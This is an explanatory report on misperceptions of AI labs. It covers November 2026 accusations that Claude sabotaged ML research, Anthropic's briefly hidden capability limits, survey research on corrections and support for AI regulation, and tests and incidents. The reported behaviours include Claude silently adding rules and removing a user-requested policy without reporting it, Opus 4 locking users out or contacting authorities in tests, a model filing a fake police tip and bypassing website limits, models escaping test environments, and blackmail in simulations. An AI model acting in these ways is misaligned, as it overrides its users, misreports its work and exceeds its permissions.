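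Anthropic dropped the secrecy but kept the restriction, as Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* pointed out. Willison would have preferred it to drop both. A review on the forum LessWrong, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the hidden version a serious mistake but said the company had legitimate reasons not to help others build frontier models.

Anthropic revised its *System Card* (2026) on 11 June. According to the changelog, the new text replaces an earlier description of the initial safeguards. A section on the model's welfare still mentions that the first design involved "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities", and that early prototypes, though not the released version, had caused repeated failures of reasoning. Anthropic's own documents therefore show that it once secretly weakened Claude's answers.

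### What users claimed in November

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Pietro Schirano, a developer and former Anthropic contractor, wrote on X on 24 November that Claude would try to "sabotage the work at every stage" if people used it for research, meaning machine learning research. He said he had built a tool that sent such work to OpenAI's or Google's models instead. The post drew nearly 3 million views, according to MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects* (2026).

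Three days later a developer who posts as Astropulse compared two image models built from his own work. The one made with Claude had trained for 24,000 steps, and the one made with Google's Gemini 4 Neon for only 4,000. He then had Gemini audit his other projects and reported that Claude had "spiked every codebase it touched". He said that removing Claude's changes made his models run 1.6 times faster.

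Jake Kozloski, who runs a dating service called Keeper AI, claimed that Claude had "silently added rules" to ignore users' stated preferences about skin tone and had deliberately damaged a model for estimating IQ (Pearl, 2026, *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'*). In the logs he published, Claude apparently agreed to add a policy on race, then removed it without reporting the removal.

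Meanwhile, people were sharing screenshots of the June passage about invisible safeguards in Fable 5's system card. Unlike the forged notice of a Claude ban, the screenshots were genuine, but Anthropic had replaced the passage five months earlier.

Edwin Arbus, who works in communications at Anthropic, replied to Schirano on 25 November that the company doesn't "degrade answers about AI research at serving time", meaning while the model is answering users. In a longer reply on the 27th, he wrote that Claude "has not been trained to sabotage work", though it makes mistakes that other AI agents might spot. He acknowledged that Anthropic had hidden some limits for two days in June and called that a mistake. He said the circulating screenshots came from the outdated card.

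Arbus also conceded that Anthropic had held back some of Fable 5.2's research skills during training, so that in areas such as writing kernels (the low-level code that runs on AI chips) the model was about as good as the older Opus 5.5. This sounded new to many readers, but Anthropic had announced it two weeks before Schirano's post. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) said that the company had limited advances in the skills that could most directly accelerate AI development, but had not touched ordinary machine-learning research or agentic coding, and did not alter these capabilities while serving the model.

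Arbus attributed the remaining complaints to "overcaution". On long tasks, he wrote, Claude can become too attached to rules it has made up for itself, and users can ask it to list and delete them. He was denying that Anthropic intended the behavior more than he was denying what users saw. If Kozloski's logs are accurate, Claude disregarded an instruction without telling anyone, which is a serious product fault whatever the cause. Pearl treats intent as the difference between the June and November cases, which is fair to Anthropic but little comfort to a customer with a broken project.

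| Claim | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| Anthropic secretly weakened Claude's answers on frontier AI development | True for about two days in June 2026, by its own admission |
| Anthropic still does this | Anthropic denies it, and nobody has published evidence for it |
| Anthropic made Fable 5.2 weaker at some AI research than it could have been | True, and announced at launch |
| Claude sabotages machine-learning work in general | Unsupported |
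| Claude sometimes overrides instructions without reporting it | Plausible from users' logs, and close to what Anthropic calls overcaution |

### What outsiders could check

Anyone could check much of Anthropic's account by reading the launch announcement or comparing the screenshots with the revised card and its dated changelog. The developer documentation also describes what a blocked request looks like. *Claude als Saboteur?* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the interface returns a refusal with a category for work that might help develop competing models, and that Anthropic warns that harmless machine-learning work can trigger it. A developer who sees that notice has triggered the documented safeguard.

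Nobody outside Anthropic could check its most important claim, that it doesn't degrade answers while serving them. People learned of the June limits from Anthropic's own card, within hours of the model's release, not from users' measurements. That makes it hard to argue that someone would have noticed if the company had brought the limits back.

The accusers' evidence was even weaker. Drew Breunig (2026) wrote in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* that he had not yet seen anyone publish a full session record or a repeatable experiment. Astropulse had compared single runs and used a rival company's model as the judge. The Chinese technology site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu) reports in *刚刚，A社否认“投毒AI研究”* (2026) that when one outsider, Xinya Du, corrected his experiment, the gap shrank to 7%, which was not statistically significant.

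Several people treated Claude's own confession as proof. Schirano said that Claude would admit to a "mistake" when he challenged it. But Breunig points out that a model will almost always apologise to an annoyed user, even for a good decision, and suggests that readers test this by scolding a model for good work. A confession that would come either way is not evidence of a mistake. Routine corporate denials are uninformative for the same reason.

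Breunig had run into similar trouble. During some unusual experiments, Claude treated passing remarks as instructions and changed several variables at once without telling him, so he had to find the changes and repeat the runs. He has seen the same thing with OpenAI's GPT and the Chinese model GLM, and he says it also happens with models whose guardrails users have removed. He attributes it to labs training models to continue without checking with the user. That explanation fits the complaints about dating software and image models better than a plan to hinder rival AI labs does.

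It doesn't explain everything. Breunig also cites a benchmark of AI research on which Fable 5.2 scores below GLM-5.3, as one might expect if Anthropic had held back the model's skills in that area. Cornelißen adds that the training limit has a blurred boundary and may affect work that users regard as ordinary machine learning.

Researchers could distinguish these explanations by giving Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 the same long tasks many times, some in AI development and some in other kinds of programming, and having people grade the results without knowing which model produced them. If the training limit is the cause, Fable 5.2 should lose its usual advantage only on the narrow topics that Anthropic named. If overcaution is the cause, both models should break instructions on all kinds of long tasks, as Arbus says they do. Covert interference would be the best remaining explanation if Fable 5.2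 fell well below Opus 5.5 on AI development but did as well as expected elsewhere, though an over-broad training limit could produce the same pattern. Cornelißen had found no independent investigation by 28 November.

### Bias or reasonable inference

The response to Anthropic's denial can look like plain bias. People who already disliked the company took bad code as proof of a plot, accepted a chatbot's apology as a confession, and passed around an old document as if it were current. Like the people in Willison's story about the Facebook microphone, they trusted one vivid experience over any argument. The June limits may also have kept influencing people who knew Anthropic had withdrawn them.

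But the suspicion was better founded than most rumours. Less than six months earlier, Anthropic had done what Schirano alleged. It had the technical means, and it still had its reasons for worrying about other developers. Someone who learned all this in June was right to think a repeat more likely. Breunig thought the sabotage claims were unsubstantiated but still wrote that "the trust is gone" and blamed Anthropic's decision in June.

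A company's past conduct affects how likely readers think an accusation is before they see the denial. If the denial has a likelihood ratio of 6, like the specific denial in the table, a reader who started at 2% ends up at about 0.3%, while one who started at 50% ends up at 14%. They still disagree, though both have responded correctly to the same evidence. Distrust based on past conduct becomes bias when a person's estimate doesn't move at all, or when weak evidence such as an extracted confession pushes it close to certainty.

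Past conduct also justifies suspicion only of similar conduct. The hidden limits applied to a narrow class of requests about building frontier models, and Anthropic expected them to affect about three in every 10,000 requests. They are a reason to wonder about an answer on training infrastructure, but they do almost nothing to explain why Claude removed a rule from a dating app. Most of the November complaints that reporters described in detail resembled the dating app case or concerned small personal projects.

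Anthropic disclosed the June limits itself, in an obscure paragraph of a 319-page document, and dropped them within about two days. A company intent on deceiving its customers would have left the paragraph out. But the disclosure did not help the users whose trust was at stake, those who received weakened answers without having read it.

Willison worried in 2023 that indiscriminate disbelief would eventually protect companies that lie. If people assume that every lab trains on everything and sabotages its rivals, proof that one has done so changes nobody's mind, and the lab loses little by being caught. He thought labs could reduce the problem by explaining how they train their models and by publishing the kind of detailed account that large platforms release after an outage. For the November complaints, that would mean Anthropic publishing, with users' permission, what Claude did and why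 in some of the sessions they sent in.

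## How labs disclose and word their policies

Publishing session records might have helped Anthropic in November, but only after the accusations had spread. Before anyone accuses them of anything, labs decide how much of their rules and test results to publish, how to word them, and which employees may discuss them in public. People can misread whatever a lab publishes, and they fill the gaps with guesses when it publishes less. A lab can also publish something where almost nobody will look, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's hidden limits. Most of the well-documented cases involve Anthropic, so they are a weaker guide to what would happen to other labs.

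### How a test result became a "feature"

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a system card that described its behaviour in safety tests. In some tests, the model worked for a user engaged in serious wrongdoing, could run programs through a command line, and had standing instructions that included something like "take initiative". In those conditions it often took drastic action, such as locking users out of systems or sending mass emails to journalists and the police. Anthropic wrote in the card, which VentureBeat quotes, that earlier models had done the same less readily, and warned that Claude Opus 4 could misfire if its information was incomplete or misleading.

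Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher who studies whether its models behave as intended, summarised the tests that day in a thread on X. In one post, he wrote that if Claude thought a user was doing something "egregiously immoral", such as faking data in a drug trial, it would contact the press and regulators, try to lock the user out, or do all of these. The conditions were in the previous post, where he warned people to be careful about telling Opus to "be bold" when it had access to real-world tools. Anyone who saw only the second post, in a repost or a screenshot, read a general statement about how Claude treats its users.

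Many developers took it that way. Ben Hyak, co-founder of a company that monitors AI systems, wrote that Opus would "CALL THE POLICE or LOCK YOU OUT OF YOUR COMPUTER". The system card does mention law enforcement, but Hyak left out the conditions. VentureBeat at first called the behaviour a "feature" and later corrected itself, because Anthropic had not designed it. Anthropic's testers had got the model to act this way in extreme situations, and the company listed the behaviour as a concern. BGR said that Claude would not suddenly report its readers to the police, but still called the behaviour a "feature", in quotation marks.

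Bowman deleted the post, saying that people were taking it out of context, and replaced it with one that put the conditions and the behaviour in the same sentence. He added, "This isn't a new Claude feature and it's not possible in normal usage." He was right that it wasn't a new feature, but his claim about normal usage went further than the system card, in which Anthropic advised users to be cautious with instructions of this kind. That advice implies that people other than Anthropic's testers could give them. Bowman's replacement post called the prompting style "unusual but not super exotic", and his original thread had predicted that such incidents would become more common as people used Opus as an autonomous agent.

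Bowman's reassurance was right for a person chatting with Claude in a browser, who had little to worry about, but too strong for a company that gave Claude an email tool and told it to act boldly. Such a company had good reason to test Claude first.

One developer wrote that the affair made him root a little more for OpenAI. But OpenAI's models might have done the same in the same tests without anyone publishing the result. Anthropic later tested models from several developers in a related set of simulations, and in at least some of them every developer's models behaved harmfully, for example by resorting to blackmail. This makes it plausible that rival models would also have reported users, though it doesn't establish how often. Opus 4 reported users more readily than its predecessors, so models do differ. A customer who left Claude over the post probably moved to a model they knew less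 about.

### A false tip and a true report

Seventeen months later, Anthropic had a more serious incident to disclose. In July 2026, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages, including one on the Philadelphia Police Department's site for unsolved murders. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model filled in the tip form, writing "I may have information regarding this case" and describing a sighting it had made up. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not told it to avoid filling in forms.

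The police department's website treated Claude's fake murder tip as spam, so homicide detectives never received it. Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent the tip. It told the police nine days later and published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) on 9 October. The report also covered cases in which Claude had exploited software flaws or got around limits on websites. According to Stan's *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (2026), the New York Times added that the company's agents had filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the State Department, which processed none of them.

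Reporters mostly got this story right but disagreed about which part mattered. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) led with the workarounds, probably because it appeared in a publication for people who run websites. Euronews' *US police criticise Anthropic after Claude AI submits false information* (2026) led with the police, who called the delay "unacceptable" but found no sign of unauthorised access to their systems. Anthropic emphasised that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

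Restoring the missing conditions removed most of the grounds for the complaint against Anthropic in May 2025. In October 2026, a reader who knew every detail, including the test, the spam filter and the gap in the instructions, could still be angry that a company's model had sent invented evidence to the police. The police and Anthropic agreed about what had happened but judged it differently, so the company had no misperception to correct.

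The story could still lead to a related misperception. ABC News did not mention the testing in its headline, and neither did Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026). Someone who half-remembered the forged notice about a Claude user might take either headline as confirmation that Claude informs on people, even though the tip was not about a user.

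Anthropic also had limited control over who told the story. It did not name the affected organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so it gave less detail about each case. According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, the Philadelphia police identified themselves in a statement that announced Anthropic's report before it appeared. The party with the strongest complaint therefore gave the first public account of the incident.

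### Whether candour is penalised

The Philadelphia case is good evidence that disclosure can hurt a lab. The police's filter had already discarded the tip, and they didn't know about it until Anthropic told them. If Anthropic had kept quiet, probably nobody would have found out. Instead, the company got a public rebuke and headlines about a fake murder tip, and White House officials said that AI firms must notify affected parties and fix security incidents involving their models.

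A lab's disclosure can lead to alarming headlines even when it reports that a risk is low. In February 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of the risk that its models would cause harm largely on their own initiative, and judged that risk low but not negligible. It also reported that in certain tests two models had helped "in small ways" with efforts towards chemical weapons and other "heinous crimes". *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (Axios, 2026) included the overall judgement in its text but used the most alarming phrase in its headline.

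The number of incidents a lab discloses is a poor basis for comparing labs because it depends heavily on how hard each lab searched. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test sessions in which Claude could have reached the internet. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic found three incidents. If each was a single session, that is about one in 47,000. At that rate, a lab that checked 1,000 sessions would have had about a 2% chance of finding any. Anthropic later widened its search, as the title of The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* indicates.

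Another drawback of early disclosure is that later details may weaken the first account. In July, Anthropic explained that a misunderstanding with its testing partner had left internet access on, although Claude had been told it was in a simulation without access. In September, The Next Web reported a detail more awkward for the company, that in one case the model Mythos 5 had kept insisting it was in a simulation despite clear evidence around it that it wasn't.

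Labs also draw criticism when they disclose little. AI safety researchers criticised Google for publishing Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card about three weeks after releasing the model in March 2025, and OpenAI for releasing GPT-4.1 the following month without a system card. This criticism probably reached far fewer people than Bowman's post did, because a missing document contains no striking behaviour to quote. The comparison supports the view that candour is penalised, though it rests on a few cases that differ in many other ways.

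A penalty for candour is only the extra harm a lab suffers by disclosing something rather than staying silent. That harm is large when outsiders would never have found out, and small or even negative when they would have. OpenAI was sued after disclosing its breach of Hugging Face, but the suit concerned the breach itself, which Hugging Face might have discovered anyway. Similarly, people were angry that Anthropic had secretly weakened Fable 5's answers, but they would surely have been angrier to learn it from a leak.

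Nobody appears to have measured whether labs fare better when they disclose an incident themselves than when someone else exposes it. A proper test would match incidents of similar severity at different labs and compare the coverage, lost customers and official action that followed. It would miss the incidents that labs successfully hid, which would make silence look riskier than it is.

The benefits of candour are harder to see than the drawbacks. A lab that has admitted embarrassing things is more credible when it later denies something, and customers learn what to test before they give a model powerful tools. Anthropic's disclosures led to some practical change, as when the company cut off live internet access in its internal tests after the October report.

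### A rule against cruelty

On 8 October 2026, a day before the report on the false tip, Anthropic announced a new usage policy that took effect on 12 November. The update covered influence campaigns, elections, weapons, surveillance and high-risk uses such as medical advice. It also prohibited "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models".

In August 2025, Anthropic began letting some Claude models end abusive conversations, as part of its work on whether AI models might have interests that deserve protection. Claude is supposed to do this only as a last resort, and not when the user may be at risk of self-harm or of harming others (Goa, 2026, *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects*). Anthropic has published no figures on how often Claude ends conversations this way.

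Anthropic states the rule in its *Usage Policy*, which sets the terms for customers, and in its summary for the public, the *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026). The two versions differ in important ways.

| | Policy | Announcement |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic prohibits | Sustained and needless abuse or cruelty towards its models | The same, but only in extreme cases where users are repeatedly cruel for no discernible purpose |
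| Frustration, pushback, dark fiction, testing and research | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| What can happen to the user | For any suspected violation, anything from a warning to the loss of access | Claude can end the conversation |

A novelist who reads only the policy would not learn that dark fiction is allowed. Anthropic could easily have included the exclusions, as it did in other sections. The section on breaking into computer systems exempts authorised security research, and the one on surveillance exempts journalism under certain conditions. The words "sustained and needless" arguably exclude dark fiction, but readers have to infer that.

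Headline writers differed in how much of the rule they kept. Shanklin (2026), in *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'*, used the rule's words. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* dropped "sustained and needless", and Tech Times UK's *Anthropic Says You Can't Be Cruel to Claude Anymore* (2026) dropped every limit. The A.V. Club's *Anthropic updates policies to outlaw "abusing" its imaginary friends* mocked the policy. The last three articles all gave the limits or exclusions below the headline. Readers of the full articles would have understood the rule quite well, but someone who saw only the headlines could have concluded that Anthropic punishes people for swearing at a chatbot.

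The articles were less reliable about punishment. Sood (2026) wrote in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* that the policy doesn't explicitly mention banning users, and The A.V. Club wrote that the changes stopped short of suggesting bans for rudeness. Neither is quite wrong, since the cruelty clause has no penalty attached and rudeness alone doesn't break it. But Anthropic reserves the right to suspend or end access over any suspected violation, including of this clause. CubicleZombie (2026), a reader who submitted the story to the technology forum Slashdot, got closer to the text, writing in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty Toward Claude* that repeated cruelty could lead to account restrictions and that frustration and criticism remain acceptable.

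Much of the argument didn't depend on misreading the policy. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Usage Policy Ban on 'Abusive or Cruel Behavior' Toward Claude AI* (2026), critics warned that the rule encourages people to treat machines as though they had feelings. The article also raised the question of how Anthropic would judge borderline cases. Clearer wording could settle that question, but the critics' warning is an objection to the rule itself.

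The cruelty rule also drew attention away from changes that may affect more people. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, reported that Anthropic had dropped its blanket ban on using Claude for personalised vote targeting and removed journalism from its list of high-risk uses. Anthropic had put abuse of its models last in its list of changes, so the order of a company's summary evidently has little influence on which change people talk about.

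### Showing what changed

The ChatGPT rumour became distorted as it spread, partly because few readers could see OpenAI's old and new wording together. A dated log with both versions side by side would have let a reporter check whether "no longer" was accurate in a minute, instead of waiting for someone to find an archived copy. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) gives its effective date and links to the previous version, which is more useful than a one-line changelog entry, but readers must still compare two long documents themselves.

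Outside services have tried to fill this gap. In March 2026, ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded that Anthropic had removed a subtitle from its usage policy and changed nothing else. People who notice that the page is different and suspect a more serious change can quickly check it against such a note. The service's October summary of the new policy was less helpful. It covered weapons, professional advice and enforcement but left out the cruelty rule, the change that received the most attention. A model wrote the summary, and the service warns that no person read it.

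Publishing a full comparison of old and new wording mostly burdens the company, because lawyers and journalists can question every change, including those the company would prefer not to explain. OpenAI, for example, would have had to draw attention to its narrower clause on professional advice. A log of every minor edit may also make the important changes harder to find.

Plain summaries solve that problem, but a summary may not match the rule. With the cruelty rule, most of the reassurance was in the summary. A company can reduce this risk by copying any exclusion it announces into the policy, though this makes the policy longer.

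Labs can directly address the most common mistake in the ChatGPT case by announcing what has not changed. Anthropic did this in October when it wrote that most of the updates clarified existing rules, and that it had already prohibited networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites. Rijo's headline still presented the rule on fake sites as a new ban. Part of it may have been new, since the clause on misleading search engines and AI systems is more specific than Anthropic's description of the old rules. A lab's reassurances also have to match the policy text, and the employee's post about the Agent SDK did not.

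Anthropic also promises to email customers when it updates its usage policy. These emails come directly from the company and can reach people before a viral post does. But a cautious company will send one for every small revision, and people who receive many such messages stop reading them.

### Warning readers and choosing who speaks

A lab that expects a particular misreading can warn against it in advance. Anthropic did this in the introduction to its later study of blackmail and similar behaviour, which noted that everything described had happened in controlled simulations and that the names were fictional. Nobody has tested how much this helped. The experiments on AI-generated misinformation described earlier found that a general warning beforehand did little, which suggests that a specific one has a better chance. The Opus 4 case suggests that the placement of a warning matters too.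 Bowman's warning came one post too early. His replacement post put the condition in the sentence that people were likely to quote, which made it much harder to misuse.

This makes the wording somewhat less clear and forceful. A sentence with many conditions is duller, and fewer people will share it, which is partly the intent. Naming the misreading can also introduce it to people who would never have thought of it. Headline writers can still leave out caveats, as happened with the "heinous crimes" article, so a lab that uses a vivid phrase in a sober report should expect to see the phrase quoted without them.

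Letting staff post freely has advantages. Bowman had helped run the tests, and he answered quickly and included findings unflattering to his employer. In the pet-food experiment described earlier, support from an employee made a company's reply more persuasive. But VentureBeat described one critic as attacking Anthropic's "stated policy and feature", even though Bowman had stated on his X profile that his views weren't his employer's. The outlet also headed its account of his rewording "Anthropic researcher changes tune", which made deleting the post look like a retreat.

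A single official channel avoids such slips but tends to be slow and uninformative. When VentureBeat asked about the backlash, a spokesperson pointed to the system card, which was the most accurate source available but a poor answer for someone who wanted to know whether Claude might email the police. A sensible compromise would be for staff to write freely about their work but have a colleague check any sentence about what a model does to users, because strangers will repeat those sentences. The check would make posts slower and less spontaneous, and Bowman's colleagues might have missed the problem too, since they knew the conditions as well as he did.

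A lab facing a small rumour has to decide whether to respond at all. A rumour that few people repeat usually dies out by itself, and a denial from an account with millions of followers would spread it much further. But waiting is a mistake if people are repeating it readily. The lab can't tell early on which kind of rumour it faces, especially when the claim moves between sites. Anthropic took a middle course with the fake blog post by answering a fact-checker, so people who looked the claim up could find a reply. Most people who had already seen the screenshot would never look it up, so the reply would not reach them.

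## How beliefs about labs affect trust and support for regulation

A person who learns that the Claude ban notice was a forgery has corrected a false belief about Anthropic, but may not think better of the company or change their mind about AI laws. Researchers who measure both factual beliefs and attitudes often find that corrections change the beliefs much more. Most of them have studied politicians and immigration, so their results apply to AI labs only by analogy.

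### Belief echoes

*Belief Echoes* (Thorson, 2016) reports three experiments in which negative political information continued to affect people's attitudes after a correction had effectively discredited it. These effects, which Thorson called belief echoes, appeared even when the correction came immediately, as it does for few real rumours. Belief echoes differ from the continued influence effect, in which people still use a false claim to explain events, because someone may like a politician less without using the claim to explain anything.

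Her dissertation, also called *Belief Echoes* (2013), describes two ways this can happen. An affective echo is largely unconscious and arises because a negative claim affects people's judgement more strongly than its correction does. A cognitive echo comes from deliberate reasoning, in which people accept that a claim about a candidate is false but conclude that its existence makes other negative claims more likely to be true. Affective echoes appeared among supporters of both parties, whereas cognitive echoes were more likely when the claim fit a person's politics.

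A cognitive echo about Anthropic might be the thought that nobody would forge a ban notice from a company that never reported anyone. Such reasoning isn't always a mistake. Someone who checks the Gmail rumour finds that Google's software does process email for its smart features, and may trust Google less because of this. When an experimenter invents a politician and then clears him completely, any lasting damage comes from the false claim, but lasting distrust of a real lab may instead be a reasonable response to what people learned while checking the rumour.

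Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026), in *Learning From False Stories*, measured a similar lingering effect for beliefs about companies. They paid 1,500 people to guess what share of analysts had rated a hypothetical company positively, starting from a neutral 50%. Participants saw one analyst's verdict, sometimes with a short story supporting it, and then learned whether it concerned that company or a different one. If it concerned a different one, their guesses should have returned to 50%. Instead, they stayed about 1 percentage point away in the direction of the verdict when it came alone, and 4.2 points away when it came with a story.

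Stories that neither praised nor criticised the company had no such extra effect. About a third of the effect came from people who said the story had not influenced them. The four-point change is small, and Musolff and colleagues measured it immediately. But participants had no earlier opinion of these companies and knew for certain that the story was irrelevant. If the result carries over to labs, the forged notice, which implies a story about a user and the police, should leave a larger effect than the bare claim that ChatGPT had stopped giving legal advice.

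### Correcting the fact and leaving the opinion

In September 2016, Nyhan, Porter and colleagues tested fact-checks of Donald Trump on two samples totalling about 4,200 Americans (*Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?*). A control group read about birdwatching. The others read a news article about Trump's convention speech, which had suggested that crime was rising. Some versions added official figures showing a long-term fall in crime, and some of those also quoted Trump's campaign chairman rejecting the figures.

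The fact-check changed beliefs about crime. In one sample, Trump's supporters in the control group scored 4.17 on a five-point scale of how much they thought crime had risen, compared with 3.31 for those who read the figures and 3.62 for those who also read the chairman's objection. But their opinion of Trump did not change significantly. They also rated the article as less accurate and less fair when it contained the fact-check, although their beliefs had moved towards it.

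Nyhan and colleagues ran a second experiment on the night of the first presidential debate, correcting Trump's claim that thousands of jobs were leaving Michigan and Ohio. Supporters of both candidates became more accurate about unemployment there. Five days later, the correction had no measurable effect on how much people liked Trump or how they planned to vote. His supporters were only somewhat less likely to say he had won the debate.

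By then most Americans had a settled opinion of Trump, and one wrong statistic was a small part of it. The case also differs from a rumour about a lab because Trump had made the false claims himself, so correcting them should, if anything, have counted against him, whereas correcting a false rumour about Google clears the company. In both cases, though, people may keep a judgement after learning that the fact it seemed to rest on was wrong.

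Work on immigration raises the further possibility that the judgement came before the mistaken belief. Good Authority, a political science site, reports that Americans in one earlier study put the foreign-born share of the population at 28% when it was 12%. People with higher estimates also tend to be more hostile to immigration, but *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* (Hopkins, Sides and Citrin, 2019) found that correcting the number had no consistent effect on attitudes in seven experiments over 11 years.

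Hopkins, Sides and Citrin's 2016 draft describes the early experiments, in which people rated their preferred level of immigration on a five-point scale where 5 meant cutting it a lot. In 2006, people who guessed the foreign-born share and then heard the true figure averaged 3.74, against 3.51 for those who only guessed, so the correction seemed to have made them more restrictive. The 2008 result was the opposite, with people who were simply told the figure averaging 3.53, against 3.83 for guessers. The researchers then ran both versions in two surveys in 2010, which together showed only small, inconsistent effects. People whose guesses were furthest from the truth did not react differently from the rest.

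Hopkins and colleagues concluded that an inflated estimate may result from disliking immigration rather than cause the dislike. Rovelo, Hyde and Landgrave gave Americans correct information about Mexican immigrants' use of welfare and again found little change in attitudes (*Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes?*, 2026). They point to motivated reasoning and "shifting goalposts".

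The same could be true of Google. A person who already dislikes the company will readily believe the rumour that it trains Gemini on private email, and will still dislike Google after accepting that the rumour is unsupported. Counting the people who both distrust Google and believe the rumour would then greatly overstate how much distrust the rumour had caused.

### When attitudes do follow the facts

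Some corrections affect trust as well as factual beliefs. In the weeks before the 2020 American election, Bailard, Porter and Gross (2022) showed fact-checks of Trump's false claims to a nationally representative sample. The fact-checks increased confidence in the integrity of the election, mostly among Democrats and independents, but had no detectable effect on voting.

The closest evidence to the case of lab policies comes from research on refugee policy. An experiment in *Misperceptions about Refugee Policy* (Abdelaaty and Thorson, 2022) compared explaining how existing policy works, such as how the government admits refugees, with correcting beliefs about outcomes, such as the share of refugees who receive welfare. Explaining the policy substantially raised support for refugees, but correcting beliefs about outcomes did not have the same effect. Thorson found a similar pattern in the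 research for *The Invented State*. People who learned how Social Security, refugee policy and a welfare programme for poor families work approved of them more and changed their view of which policies should take priority.

These results don't necessarily contradict the others. People form their opinion of a presidential candidate over years, but their opinion of an admissions process depends largely on what they think the process is. By that reasoning, correcting the Gmail rumour should improve people's opinion of Gmail's privacy terms more than their opinion of Google. Corrections may do more to improve opinions of less familiar companies such as Anthropic, since many people have no long-standing view of them.

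Whether accurate information improves or worsens people's attitudes depends on what the truth is. Thorson's participants learned things that made government programmes look better, but a careful account of a lab's privacy terms can easily make the lab look worse than the reader had assumed, even while it refutes a more extreme claim.

### Distrust and support for AI rules

The most detailed evidence on AI comes from the AIMS project, which tracks public attitudes to AI and surveyed 1,099 American adults between May and July 2023. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* uses this survey to test the prediction that people who trust AI companies want less regulation. Participants rated their support for slowing AI development and for banning some advanced systems, such as AI smarter than humans. The researchers measured trust in the industry by combining answers to three questions, including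 whether the makers of language models put safety before profit.

Trust in the industry had a correlation of −0.41 with support for slowing AI and −0.26 with support for bans. The table shows the results with age, politics and other characteristics held constant. Each number is how much support differs, in standard deviations, when the row's attitude differs by one standard deviation. The second column for each policy also controls for how dangerous people think AI is.

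| | Slowing AI | Slowing AI, with perceived risk | Banning advanced AI | Banning advanced AI, with perceived risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI systems | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Trust in government to regulate AI | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Perceived risk | | 0.49 | | 0.59 |

People's sense of danger from AI predicts their policy views much better than their trust in companies does. When the analysis accounted for perceived danger, the link between company trust and support for slowing AI halved, and the link with support for bans disappeared. People may distrust companies because they think AI is dangerous, in which case perceived danger explains both the distrust and the support for rules. Or they may think AI is dangerous because they distrust the companies building it, in which case distrust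 affects their policy views by making AI seem more dangerous. A survey that questions people only once can't distinguish between these explanations.

The survey also cannot show that rumours cause distrust. Distrustful people may be quicker to believe bad claims about a lab, and a general wariness of new technology could cause the distrust, the belief and the support for regulation. The survey took place in 2023, so the link between distrust and support for regulation existed before any of the viral claims about ChatGPT, Gmail or Claude in 2025 and 2026.

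Even if the whole link between trust and support for slowing AI were causal, a rumour would probably have a small effect on policy views. If a rumour lowered average trust in AI companies by 0.2 standard deviations (a little over a third of a point on the seven-point scale), support for slowing AI would rise by 0.2 × 0.27, or about 0.05 standard deviations. That is 0.08 points on a seven-point scale, or about 0.04 points using the smaller coefficient.

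Even that may be too high, because people who trust companies also tend to trust the government. A rumour that makes people cynical about institutions in general could lower both kinds of trust. Support for rules is higher among people who trust companies less, but lower among people who have less trust in the government's ability to regulate AI. If both fell by 0.2 standard deviations, the effects would almost cancel out.

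The AIMS survey asked about AI companies as a group, while most rumours concern one lab. A user who stops trusting Anthropic may move to OpenAI, as the developer who reacted to Bowman's post was inclined to do, and may trust the industry as much as before. Anthropic would then lose customers, but demand for regulation would not grow. Polls on named labs could detect such a shift, but only if pollsters asked the same questions shortly before and after a rumour. If one lab scored below another in a single poll, the cause could be its products, its politics or its fame rather than a rumour.

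### How much room a rumour has

Public support for regulating AI is already high. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents in all seven countries agreed strongly that AI requires regulation. People who saw AI as risky agreed more strongly, as in the AIMS survey, but trust in technology firms was not significantly associated with support for regulation.

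Lundgren and Tallberg also ran a conjoint experiment, in which people chose between two proposals with randomly varied features, to estimate how much each feature affected the choice. Each proposal favoured either safety or innovation, gave control to either governments or companies, and applied either nationally or internationally. Favouring safety rather than innovation made people about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal, roughly four times the effect of either of the other features. Even the less popular options scored above the midpoint when people rated them separately.

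The two surveys had conflicting results on trust in companies, perhaps because they asked different questions. Nearly anyone can agree that AI requires regulation, including someone who trusts OpenAI and wants light rules. Trust may matter more to whether people support slowing or banning development, which is a bigger demand. The AIMS survey also took place two and a half years earlier and covered only Americans.

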